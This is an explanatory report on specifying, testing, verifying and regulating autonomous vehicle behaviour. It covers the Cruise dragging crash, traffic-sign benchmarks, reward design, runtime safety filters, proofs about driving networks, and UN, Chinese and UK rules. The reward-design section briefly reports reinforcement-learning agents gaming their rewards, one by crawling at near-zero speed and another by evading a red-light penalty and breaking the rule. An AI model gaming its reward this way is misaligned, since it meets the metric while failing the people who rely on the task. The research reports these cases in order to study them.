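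Koopman argues that a car should establish the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone who may be underneath it, before it moves again. As a formula, the rule could be:

G [stopped after hitting a possible person ⇒ (ego vehicle stays still W release)]

"Release" could mean that the car has located the person at a safe distance, or that emergency responders have allowed it to move. Under this rule, the Cruise car would have stayed still despite the errors about the side impact and the map, because it had detected the only fact the rule required, that it had hit something other than a vehicle.

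Either better perception or a better rule would therefore have prevented the dragging. A better rule is the more dependable fix because it also covers undiscovered perception errors. Cruise recalled 950 systems and reported that, with its update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October. The updated subsystem both detects collisions and chooses the response, and Cruise did not state in its recall filing which of these functions changed.

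Under the stricter rule, a car that hits an empty cardboard box may block a lane until somebody checks under it. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis could have influenced Cruise's design, but he still considers a short wait for remote assistance justified. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over.

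### Hand signals and emergency scenes

Pulling over is normally good behaviour, but it became harmful because a crash had changed the situation. Emergency scenes can change many rules at once. A police officer may direct cars through a red light or onto the wrong side of the road, and a fire hose may lie across an otherwise open lane.

Robotaxis have often handled emergency scenes badly. Koopman notes numerous incidents in which Cruise vehicles interfered with emergency responders, as well as a collision with a fire truck in August 2023 that injured a passenger. Developers cannot simply exclude emergencies from the operational design domain (ODD), because one can begin on any street while the car is already there.

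The rule "If an authorised person directs the car, obey that person instead of the traffic light" is easy to write, but its predicates are hard to define. The car has to decide whether the person is authorised, whether the gesture is meant for this car, and what the gesture means. If "authorised" covers only people in police uniform, the car will ignore a road worker with a stop sign, but if it covers anyone who waves, a passer-by can send the car through a red light.

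If the system asks a remote assistant, a person makes the judgement and may also get it wrong, as one did with the school bus in Austin in January 2026.

### Completeness and the duty to fall back

Koopman quotes Cruise staff who called the crash an "insane hypothetical". That particular sequence of events was very unlikely, but a fleet that drives millions of miles will encounter some unlikely sequence, and no list of situations can include every such sequence.

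A specification can be complete in a weaker sense if it requires something of the car in every situation. The simplest way is to add an "otherwise" rule, so that the car obeys the ordinary rules while the stated conditions hold and carries out a fallback when they don't. This works only if the car detects that the conditions have failed. The Cruise car didn't, because it misclassified the crash as a side impact. It already had a rule for side impacts, so an "otherwise" rule would never have applied.

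A much more general check eventually stopped the car. The pedestrian's body was resisting the movement, one rear wheel turned differently from the others, and the software treated this as a loss of driving ability. It never identified a person under the car. According to Quinn Emanuel, the car might otherwise have gone on for up to 100 feet. This is good evidence for monitors that check only whether the car is moving as expected, since they work even when nobody has predicted the cause of the problem. But the check was slow. The first sign of trouble came 3.8 seconds after the impact, and the car came to rest five seconds later.

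#### When stopping is the hazard

The goal of a fallback is usually called a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable, stopped state, and that the risk need not be minimal. Cruise had five levels of response to malfunctions. At the mildest, the car carried on until the end of its shift. At more serious levels, it pulled over, or slowed gradually while steering away from places such as junctions. If it lost its main driving functions completely, it stopped quickly in its lane.

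Stopping can itself cause a crash. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* warns that unexpected braking can cause a vehicle following closely to hit the car from behind. NHTSA had opened an investigation into hard braking by Cruise's cars in December 2022. A stopped car can also block an ambulance, and on a railway crossing it endangers its passengers.

A general fallback duty therefore has to do more than require a stop. One possible version ranks three requirements:

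1. Do not drive over any place where a person may be.
2. Leave any place where a stopped car is a serious danger, such as a railway crossing or a freeway lane.
3. Otherwise stop, call for help and follow the instructions of emergency responders.

This would have kept the Cruise car still, and it would move an undamaged car off a railway crossing. It works less well for a car whose sensors fail on a freeway. Somebody may be standing on the shoulder beside a broken-down vehicle, and with strict priority, even a tiny chance of that would keep the car in a lane where a truck might hit it. Engineers would have to weigh the two risks, and the car would have to estimate them when it can no longer sense its surroundings well.

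The car can avoid some of these choices by checking its conditions sooner. If it waits before a railway crossing until there is room on the far side, traffic ahead cannot trap it on the tracks. On a freeway, it could keep track of the last empty stretch of shoulder it saw, and slow down when the next safe stopping place is too far away.

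## Testing and training learned driving systems against written rules

A learned driving system gets its behaviour from recorded driving or from rewards, which may not state the traffic rules explicitly. To find out which rules it follows, engineers can write a checker for each rule and test the system in simulated scenes where that rule applies. Chang and colleagues did this with ranked rules for two simple agents, and Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) did it for traffic signs in *TrafficSignBench*.

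### Thirty-four traffic signs

Smirnova and colleagues took 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, most of which have equivalents elsewhere (97% in the UK, 84% in France). Some of the signs share a meaning or only end a restriction, so they give 29 kinds of test scene, in four groups:

- Priority scenes require the car to give way at junctions, roundabouts and crosswalks.
- Speed scenes have maximum or minimum limits.
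- Obstacle scenes include detours, blocked roads and lanes reserved for buses or bicycles.
- Routing scenes include no-entry signs, prohibited turns and one-way streets.

The researchers arranged the scenes so that obeying the sign requires a decision. In some priority scenes, a convoy on the main road arrives just as the ego vehicle reaches the junction. In routing scenes, the prohibited street is the shortest way to the destination. This reduces vacuous passes, where a rule holds only because it never applied. To pass a scene, the ego vehicle must obey the sign and reach its destination, so staying parked counts as a failure.

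They ran 17 planners through 5,800 test scenes. These planners receive the road layout and nearby vehicles from the simulator, so the test does not involve cameras. Eight are standard planners. Only three of these are learned, and the other five are versions of the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a hand-written formula for following the car ahead. Another eight are the same planners with extra code that enforces the sign, for example by braking hard before a stop line. The last is PlanT-2, a learned planner, after further training on the signs.

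| Planner | Reached destination | Obeyed sign and reached destination | The same, with enforcing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM, default version | 66.4% | 7.2% | 76.9% |
| PPO (reinforcement learning) | 67.9% | 3.2% | 77.4% |
| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 73.7% | 2.9% | 80.0% |
| PlanT-2 (imitation) | 56.1% | 5.9% | 67.3% |
| PlanT-2 after fine-tuning | 74.8% | 72.3% | not tested |

The standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the scenes, with two of the IDM variants tied for the highest score. However, the planners apparently could not read the signs. Smirnova and colleagues describe them as working "without explicit access to traffic rules", and the team added sign inputs to PlanT-2 only when fine-tuning it. A planner that cannot distinguish a no-entry sign from a speed limit can obey them only by chance or by using other cues in the scene.

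The low scores therefore don't show that learned planners disregard rules they know about. Two results support this reading. The enforcing code raised CaRL's score from 2.9% to 80.0% without any training. And when the researchers hid the meaning of the signs from the fine-tuned planner but left them in place as unlabelled objects, its pass rate on a sample of 580 scenes fell from 72.8% to 15.4%. The fine-tuned planner had clearly learned to use the signs, but 15.4% is a fairer figure to compare with the standard planners than 72.3%.

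The benchmark shows that a planner can score well on ordinary measures and still lack an ability. CaRL had the best driving score of the eight standard planners and the worst pass rate. Collision rates were much more closely related to pass rates overall, but they were almost unrelated to success in routing scenes, since a car can drive the wrong way down an empty street without hitting anything.

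Checking whether the planner obeyed the rule separately from whether it reached its destination also helps locate the remaining faults. The fine-tuned planner disobeyed the sign in 3.4% of the 5,800 scenes. In another 24.7%, it obeyed the sign but failed to reach its destination, often because it crashed or left the road. It did worst at crosswalks and roundabouts, where it complied about 81% of the time. Most scenes test a single sign, and the simulator always identifies the sign correctly, so a car that has to find signs with a camera would probably do worse.

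### Training with rules

The simplest way to train a system to follow a rule is to choose examples that obey it. Smirnova and colleagues ran the eight planners with enforcing code on 23,200 training scenes and discarded every drive that disobeyed the sign or failed to arrive. They kept up to two of the remaining drives per scene, ranked by speed and comfort, and trained PlanT-2 to imitate them. This method needs a planner that can already obey the rule, and any mistake in the checker carries over into the examples.

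Reinforcement learning needs a reward rather than examples of good driving, but rewards for driving are hard to write. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, applied eight simple checks to published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them. *DriveMind* (2025) describes a similar problem in agents whose only reward was a penalty for collisions. They learned to avoid collisions by driving at almost zero speed.

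Adding more reward terms does not always help. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an agent that was penalised for running a red light and for stopping without a reason, and rewarded for correct stops. The agent stopped too early, and when the researchers lowered the thresholds, it avoided the penalty altogether and learned to break the rule.

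A reward can also miss bad behavior between the moments it checks. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a score that compares a planned path with paths rated by people, but only at 3 and 5 seconds. A path could wander at other times without losing points, so the researchers added checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds for training. A temporal logic formula that begins with "always" applies to every row of the trace, so it would not have had this gap.

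The reward must also reflect how badly the car breaks a rule. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a driving score that falls to zero after any of several serious violations, such as a collision or running a red light. A scrape and a high-speed crash both score zero, so training on this reward does not favor the scrape. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses the robustness of STL formulas, which gives worse violations lower scores.

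#### Three rules from the Highway Code

Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026), in *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, used rules to train a vision-language-action model. This type of model takes images and text as input, and outputs driving commands along with a written explanation. Theirs has about two billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It first learned to imitate an automated driver in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Reinforcement learning then worked like this:

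1. For each image, the model proposes four possible commands.
2. A second vision-language model, which training leaves unchanged, lists relevant facts, such as a wet road or a pedestrian waiting to cross.
3. A simple model of the car's motion predicts the result of each command.
4. A program checks the results against three rules based on the UK Highway Code, on suitable speed, following distance and giving way.
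5. Each command gains a point for every applicable rule it satisfies and loses one for every rule it breaks, averaged over the applicable rules. It also loses points for differing from the automated driver's command.

The best version raised the overall pass rate from 92.9% to 97.6%. Before reinforcement learning, the model broke the giving-way rule every time it applied, despite the high overall pass rate. Afterwards it always followed the rule. Its compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6% to 100%. Following distance improved much less, from 0.75 to 0.80 on a scale from −1 (never complied) to 1 (always complied).

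The perfect result for giving way shows only that the car started to slow down, which is all the check requires. A car that slows from 30 to 28 miles per hour and then drives over the crossing in front of a pedestrian could pass. The reward also has no term for reaching the destination. On straight roads, the best version braked 38.7% of the time and accelerated 4% of the time, while two other versions trained on the same rules braked about 30% of the time and accelerated about 10%.

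The test cannot show whether the extra braking is sensible caution or excessive, because the model only predicted commands for about 3,600 recorded images and never drove the car. The program also depends on the second model's list of facts. If that model misses a pedestrian, the giving-way rule does not apply and the command loses no points.

*GWMDriveVLA* (2026), a benchmark for the same type of model, found a related problem. Reinforcement learning raised scores on clear images by 4.1 to 4.8 points, but it made a model already trained to cope with degraded images slightly less robust. On blurred images, that model's score fell by 0.58 points for time to collision and 0.28 for avoiding at-fault collisions, and rose by 0.29 for progress. These changes are small, but they suggest that a car can keep pressing forward when it sees poorly and should slow down.

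### Enforcing rules while the car drives

Training makes a violation less likely but does not rule it out. In the interview with Axios, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a car, unlike a chatbot, has no refresh button. Engineers can therefore add a runtime monitor, or a filter that changes unsafe commands before the car executes them. Research models often lack either safeguard. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) notes that VAD, a well-known end-to-end network, has planning constraints in its training objective but nothing to enforce them on the road. Guan and colleagues list runtime safety assurance among the field's open problems.

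*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter for TransFuser v6, an end-to-end network that uses cameras, laser sensors and radar. The filter's five rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at speed. Each rule limits either the throttle and brake or the steering. If several limits apply at once, the filter uses the strictest. It then selects the permitted command closest to the one the network proposed.

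For a red light, the limit depends on the highest speed from which the car can still stop:

v_stop = √(2 × braking rate × distance)

If the stop line is 20 metres away and the car slows by 4 metres per second each second, v_stop is about 12.6 metres per second. If the car is travelling at 15 metres per second, the filter makes it brake. At 10 metres per second, the filter leaves the network's command unchanged.

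Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested the filter in CARLA on hazards that looked different from those in the network's training. The car completed 81.3% of routes cleanly with the filter, compared with 70.7% without it, but the 70.7% figure comes from a public leaderboard rather than their own run.

| Routes with | Network alone | Network with filter |
|---|---|---|
| A collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
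| A collision with part of the road layout | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| A collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving that was too slow | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The filter mostly prevents collisions by slowing the car down, so more routes ran out of time. On familiar versions of the same hazards, where the network already drove well, the share of clean routes fell from 93.3% to 92.3%. The filter cannot plan a new path, so when the network planned a path into the oncoming lane, the filter stopped the car and left it there.

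A similar problem can arise over a whole trip. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that a car can be safe at every moment and still lose any chance of completing its task. For example, it may stay safely in the left lane until it has passed its exit. The framework's monitor predicts the situation after each command and rejects commands that would make either safety or the task impossible.

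#### When the filter cannot see the hazard

The filter on TransFuser gets most of its information from the network it is supposed to correct. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues acknowledge that the filter's corrections are safe only if the perception system detects the hazard correctly.

Radar gives the TransFuser filter a partial backup. In one test, the network treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated towards it. The radar detected something solid on the planned path, and the filter braked without identifying it. But radar cannot detect the colour of a traffic light, so it does not help with the red-light rule.

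*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) proposes a second, independent perception path, possibly one that uses no AI. This is a better safeguard than checking a network against its own output, but it helps only if the two paths tend to fail at different times.

### Proofs about steering networks

A proof has to cover every input in a defined set, not just those somebody tested. Bound propagation is a common method of proof for neural networks. A program starts with the range of each input and calculates the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer, up to the steering command.

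Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b and replaces any negative result with zero. If a and b each lie between 0 and 1, the result before the replacement lies between −1 and 2, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This range is certain to contain the true output, but it can be too wide. If a and b are always equal, the output is a, which never exceeds 1. Over many layers, such overestimates can make the final range useless.

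In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024), Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues worked with a network for a toy car on a Lego track. The network has 234,136 parameters and estimates where the centre of the track is in a 112-by-112-pixel image. They wanted to prove that very small changes to the pixels would barely move the estimate. Several verification tools could not handle the network or gave no answer. Another calculated that the estimated centre could be anywhere in the image if each pixel value could change by 0.01 on the network's input scale.

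Another version had the requirement built into its training objective. It satisfied the requirement more often on test examples, but the tool's bounds for it were no tighter.

#### Steering in fog, at night and in low sun

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, obtained useful bounds by varying much less. They trained four small end-to-end networks to steer a simulated car on two CARLA roads, a highway and an urban arterial. A separate controller held the speed at 20 miles per hour. On each road, one network learned only in clear conditions and the other also learned in fog, at night and in low sun. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 neurons. The method has four steps:

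1. At many positions along the road, the simulator draws the same view twice, once in clear conditions and once in, say, fog.
2. The researchers blend the two images. A single number, s, sets the strength of the fog from 0 (clear) to 1 (full), so the verifier has one unknown instead of thousands of pixels.
3. They divide the range of s into 16 pieces and calculate bounds on the steering for each piece. The result is the largest amount by which fog of any strength could change the steering at that position.
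4. They average these changes over all the positions and compare the average with a tolerance.

The averaging connects single images to driving. The car has 0.67 metres of spare room on each side of its lane. A constant steering error moves it sideways by

v² T² / (2L) × error

where v is the speed, T is how long the error lasts, L is the distance between the front and rear axles, and the error is in radians. With a speed of 8.94 metres per second, a duration of 1.85 seconds and an axle distance of 3 metres, an error of about 0.84 degrees uses up all the spare room. A network gets a certificate if its average change in steering cannot exceed this.

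The researchers also tested every network's driving in every condition. The method measures changes from clear weather, so its clear-weather certificates are vacuous and only the other 12 cases are informative.

| | Car stayed in its lane | Car left its lane |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | 5 | 0 |
| No certificate | 2 | 5 |

The two cases in the bottom left may not be errors, because the bound allows the fog or darkness to vary from one position to the next in the worst possible pattern, and no test drive had such a pattern.

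The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers chose the duration of 1.85 seconds by looking at which highway laps began to fail, so only the arterial is an independent test. There, the clear-trained network left its lane in full-strength fog and full-strength low sun, even though its average steering change was only 0.69 of the tolerance in the fog and 0.37 in the low sun, which should have been safe. It failed to get certificates because the change at intermediate strengths reached 1.01 times the tolerance in fog and 1.87 times in low sun.

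The laps that failed used full strength, where the average wrongly predicted success, although Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failures lay "between the test cases". The average may have been wrong because, over a whole lap, it can hide a drift to the left on one bend and to the right on another. The calculation also uses views from fixed positions, so it does not cover what the camera sees once the car drifts away from them. The certificates therefore prove a limit on the average change in steering, but not that the car stays in its lane.

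### The 2025 highway study

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car controlled by a neural network never collides, which is closer to what a driver would want. The car drives on a highway in a case study set for the ABZ 2025 conference. The network chooses whether the car brakes, keeps its speed or accelerates. It receives the positions and speeds of nearby cars as numbers, so the proof does not have to deal with images.

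Their language, differential dynamic logic, combines a program's decisions with equations for continuous motion. The formula [α]φ means "after every possible run of α, φ is true". Prebet and colleagues introduce it with a car that must stay at a positive position p and chooses a new velocity v at least every T seconds. The rule for choosing is:

p + T v > 0

If the car is at 10 metres and T is half a second, it may reverse at 15 metres per second, because it will still be at 2.5 metres when it next chooses. It may not reverse at 25 metres per second, because that would take it to −2.5 metres. Every permitted choice keeps the car's position positive until the next choice, so by induction its position always stays positive.

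The highway proof has the same structure, with stopping distances much like those in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. When the ego vehicle is behind another car, it may choose an acceleration only if it could still brake in time at its next decision. Otherwise it must brake. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs in this logic, to prove that a car that obeys this rule never hits the car ahead, however long the trip. They also proved the corresponding result for a car in front. Both proofs assume a single lane, known limits on braking and acceleration, and correct measurements.

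#### Where the simulator and the specification disagreed

When Prebet and colleagues tried to connect the proof to networks trained in the case study's simulator, they found several inconsistencies.

- In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default setting, it lowers a target speed by 5 metres per second. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15, and so speed up.
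- The specification allows for weak brakes on the ego vehicle, but the simulator always gave it full braking power.
- The specification lets the car ahead brake hard at any time. In the simulator, this rarely happened.
- The simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range.

The researchers changed the first setting and trained a new network. A verification program then searched for every situation in which the network would choose a forbidden action, and found 14,917 regions of such situations. When the car ahead braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 simulated drives that began with enough room to stop. Its training had included almost no hard braking.

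The researchers then used the rule from the proof to restrict the same network in two ways. A monitor replaced each forbidden action with braking, while a shield picked the permitted action the network rated highest. Neither version crashed in 1,000 drives with a braking car ahead.

They trained a second, smaller network, with two layers of 16 neurons, and made hard braking common in its training. It had no crashes in 1,000 test drives. Yet the verification program found 11,059 regions where the network could choose a forbidden action, and simulations starting from these regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead.

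In 40 of those situations, the car crashed in the simulator even if it braked as hard as it could, which the proof had ruled out. This happened because the simulator moves cars in small jumps instead of continuously. With smaller jumps, full braking prevented these crashes, but the network's own choices still led to a crash in almost all cases. Prebet and colleagues treated the written specification as correct, but they note that in other projects the simulator may be right and the model wrong.

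### Which properties have proofs

The proofs in these studies cover much smaller networks or much simpler surroundings than the tests do.

| Property | System | Environment | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collides with one other car | Any controller that follows the proved rule, whatever its size | Mathematical model of a single lane, with exact positions and speeds | Proved |
| Always follows that rule without a monitor | Network with two layers of 16 neurons | The same model | Disproved |
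| Average steering stays close to its clear-weather value | Networks of 5,152, 15,456 and 101,888 neurons | Blended images from two CARLA roads at 20 mph | Proved in 5 of 12 cases |
| Small pixel changes barely move the estimated track centre | Network with 234,136 parameters | Photographs of a Lego track | Not proved |
| Obeys the sign and reaches the destination | Fine-tuned PlanT-2, 37.2 million parameters | Simulator that supplies the signs | Tested only, 72.3% |
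| Satisfies three Highway Code checks | Vision-language-action model, about two billion parameters | Recorded CARLA images | Tested only, 97.6% |
| Has fewer collisions with a filter | TransFuser v6 | CARLA | Tested only |

None of these studies proves that a network driving from camera images avoids collisions. Prebet and colleagues did not use images, and Ghalan and colleagues used pairs of images from a simulator to define "fog". A proof about collisions on real roads would need a definition of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is still missing.

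## The competent human driver as the standard

Regulators can require an automated vehicle to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful person, and its manufacturer to show that it does, without writing a complete set of formal rules. The United Nations took this approach in two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, which its World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted on 24 June 2026.

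The texts have similar content but serve different legal systems. Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives those countries six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. The global regulation also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country in the agreement should then start adopting some or all of it, or explain in writing why it cannot.

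### Ordinary driving, emergencies and faults

The system must match a competent human driver and must not create unreasonable risk. The draft that NHTSA published for comment in January 2026 adds more specific duties. Consumer Reports (2026), a consumer organisation, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' association, describe these duties in their comments.

| Situation | Meaning | Examples of duties |
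|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Ordinary traffic | Obey traffic rules, respond to relevant objects, avoid disrupting traffic unreasonably, do not cause collisions |
| Critical | A collision is close or has happened | Avoid the collision or reduce its severity; afterwards, stay put |
| Failure | Part of the system has stopped working | Reach a minimal risk condition if necessary |

Some of these duties are already almost formal rules. The draft has the car "remaining stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision. Koopman argued for a similar rule after the Cruise collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects that in many parts of the United States no such agent will arrive quickly.

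The draft's ban on causing collisions is less precise. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety uses formulas to decide when a driver has failed in a duty, but the draft has no formula for "cause". The Alliance for Automotive Innovation calls the ban unachievable, citing blocked sensors, unpredictable road users and the physics of stopping. The objection is partly mistaken, since a car does not cause a crash that another driver makes unavoidable. The objection about blocked sensors is stronger, because the car may be at fault even though every part works as designed.

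The draft requires the system to "comply with traffic rules" wherever it operates, so manufacturers still have to turn local traffic codes into rules a computer can follow. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation replies that American traffic laws often call for judgement, and that separate software for every jurisdiction is not feasible. But human drivers also have to follow local rules, and a manufacturer that cannot program a city's rules into its system could leave that city out of the operational design domain.

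### The safety case

Both UN texts require the manufacturer to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle is safe enough. It consists of claims, arguments for them and evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) contrasts this approach with setting a single performance figure that every vehicle must reach.

One claim in a safety case might be that the car never passes a school bus with active signals. The argument could be that the car detects the signals in all permitted weather and light, stays stopped until they turn off, and does not let a remote assistant overrule what it detects. The evidence might include track tests, recorded encounters with buses, and thousands of simulated drives checked against the school bus formula, so a formal rule can be part of the case. But if the manufacturer forgot about remote assistants, the case would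 not cover the error that sent a car past a bus in Austin, even if the other evidence were excellent.

A competent reviewer has to look for such gaps. Consumer Reports warns that without independent assessment, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation responds that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft calls for, and that NHTSA has no legal power to approve vehicles before sale. These positions are compatible, and together they suggest that early safety cases may get a fairly shallow review.

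### Measuring "competent and careful"

Consumer Reports and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation agree that the draft does not explain how to measure a competent and careful driver. Consumer Reports wants NHTSA to add objective criteria. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation wants more research and would meanwhile rely on the absence of unreasonable risk. Unreasonable risk is no easier to measure, but its absence is already the standard in American law. NHTSA applies that standard mainly by investigating defects after cars are on the road.

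A guidance document with explanations and examples should help, though GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, notes in *ADS* (2026) that it creates no new obligations. The version dated 13 November 2026 went to the World Forum's session that month, and the Forum could adopt it in March 2027, according to the website's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

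GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed passage that treats the competent driver as a general concept. The passage calls for manufacturers to explain how they apply the concept and allow for national differences. They may compare the system with a reference driver (a model of how a person would respond) or with descriptions of good driving behaviour. They may also combine methods, and no method is presumed to be better than the others.

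#### One cut-in, with numbers

UN Regulation No. 157, an older regulation for automated lane keeping on motorways, contains a reference driver with fixed values. For example, the ego vehicle may be travelling at 25 m/s when a car travelling at 17 m/s in the next lane starts to move across in front of it. The reference driver starts to judge the risk once the other car has drifted 0.375 metres from the middle of its lane, because cars normally wander that far within their lane. The driver then brakes, building up to a deceleration of 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s².

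| Stage | Duration | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Judging the risk | 0.4 s | 3.2 m |
| Reacting, until braking starts | 0.75 s | 6.0 m |
| Building up to full braking | 0.6 s | 4.3 m |
| Full braking, until the speeds match | 0.75 s | 2.2 m |
| Total | 2.5 s | 15.7 m |

If the gap is 20 metres when the drift passes 0.375 metres, the model driver avoids the other car, so an automated system should too. If the gap is 12 metres, the model driver hits the other car at a closing speed of about 7 metres per second, so a system that also crashes has done no worse.

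The regulation also sets a direct requirement for the system, based on a reaction time of 0.35 seconds and braking of 6 metres per second per second. At this closing speed, the system must avoid a collision if the gap is more than about 8.1 metres when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 metres over the lane line. If the other car is 1.9 metres wide, its lane is 3.5 metres wide, and it moves sideways at 1 metre per second, it reaches that point about 0.7 seconds after the model driver starts judging the risk. The system therefore needs a gap of only 13.9 metres when the model driver starts judging the risk, so it must avoid some collisions that the model driver would not.

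This is reasonable because computers can react faster than people. A computer that began its 0.35-second response at the first sign of drift could avoid the crash from 8.1 metres, but it would also brake for many cars that were only wandering in their lane.

#### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo's reference driver, NIEON, is never impaired and always has its eyes on the conflict, though no real driver is that attentive all the time. Its reaction time depends on how quickly events contradict what a driver would expect. In the cut-in, NIEON would respond sooner after the start of an abrupt swerve than after the start of a slow drift. This is closer to how people behave than a fixed reaction time of 0.75 seconds, but it is harder to apply because somebody has to model what drivers expect.

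In 2022, Waymo published simulations of 16 conflicts, reconstructed from fatal crashes in Arizona, in which the simulated driver had to respond to another road user's mistake. The reference driver model, NIEON, avoided 62.5% of the collisions, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. The difference was two crashes, and Waymo designed both the software and the reference model. The test is still useful because it shows that the software can outperform a demanding reference driver in potentially fatal conflicts. But it covers only responses to immediate danger, so it doesn't test whether the car waits for a school bus on an otherwise empty road.

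### China and the United Kingdom

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721-2026, combines the general benchmark with more detailed rules. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers Level 3 systems, where a person must take over when asked, and Level 4 systems, which don't need a person to take over within their operational design domain.

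Like the UN texts, China's mandatory standard requires the system to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards, describes the checks in *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The authorities will review the company's safety management, audit its safety documents, and require third-party tests in simulation, on proving grounds and on roads. The test scenarios reflect Chinese traffic. *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* (Xiao and Ge, 2026) reports that a 17-page appendix specifies what the safety documents must contain.

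The Chinese standard is also more specific about fallbacks. If the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without obstructing traffic. It may stop in its own lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. This resolves one of the conflicts that remain when a rule only requires the car to stop, though the car still has to judge how severe the failure is. The UN texts are less settled. In September 2026, a British paper for the UN working group listed the definition of the fallback condition among its open questions.

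The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without these vehicles. The Act treats a vehicle as driving legally if it has an "acceptably low risk" of committing a traffic offence. This standard is looser than the UN draft's unqualified duty to comply, and probably more realistic for a learned system, but someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the limit should be the same at a school crossing as on an empty motorway.

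The government began gathering evidence for the principles in June 2025. Much of the legal framework was still missing a year later. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, lists secondary legislation, guidance and procedures for authorising vehicles as still to come, and expects Britain to align its technical requirements with the UN texts.

### General standards or specific rules

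A general standard covers situations that nobody listed. No regulator had foreseen that another car would throw a pedestrian under a robotaxi, but a competent driver who had just hit someone would find out where that person was before moving. An investigator can apply this standard after the crash, but it is less helpful to the engineer beforehand, because the software still needs an instruction or training that produces the right behaviour.

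General standards also avoid tying the law to current technology. Regulation No. 157 originally allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 kilometres per hour, and the UN had to amend it to raise the limit to 130. Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy at Warwick, welcomes the new texts partly because they are technology-neutral (University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026)).

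That neutrality may be hard to maintain for end-to-end networks. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group consider whether these networks need requirements of their own, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In its paper, Japan cited the difficulty of seeing how they reach decisions, reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. A rule for the whole vehicle can reveal that such a network failed, but an approval authority may also want to know whether a repair fixed the cause of the failure.

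Formal rules have the advantage that a computer gives the same verdict on the same trace, whoever built the car. With a general standard, manufacturers can choose different reference drivers. In the cut-in example, a model driver who took half a second longer to react would need 19.7 metres instead of 15.7. If two cars crashed after identical cut-ins at 18 metres, the crash would count as a failure under the quicker-reacting model but not under the slower-reacting one. A regulator could reject the slower-reacting model, but it would then be setting a numerical limit itself.

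Formal rules are also easy to recheck after each software update. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN paper on artificial intelligence in vehicles treats a retrained system as a new version that needs fresh validation. Engineers can run thousands of stored scenarios overnight and check every trace against the same formulas. Reviewing a long written argument takes much longer, and reviewers may miss a change such as the one that made Waymo's cars move off at stopped school buses.

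### Crash rates and broken rules

Some people would judge automated vehicles mainly by how often they crash. If a robotaxi fleet injures far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, delaying it over individual rules could lead to more deaths. Waymo's record supports this argument. In 56.7 million driverless miles through January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than its benchmark for human drivers.

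Deaths are too rare to measure this way even with a large fleet. The United States has roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven, so 200 million miles of average human driving would involve about 2.4 deaths. If deaths occur independently, a fleet exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would have about a 9% chance of driving that far without one.

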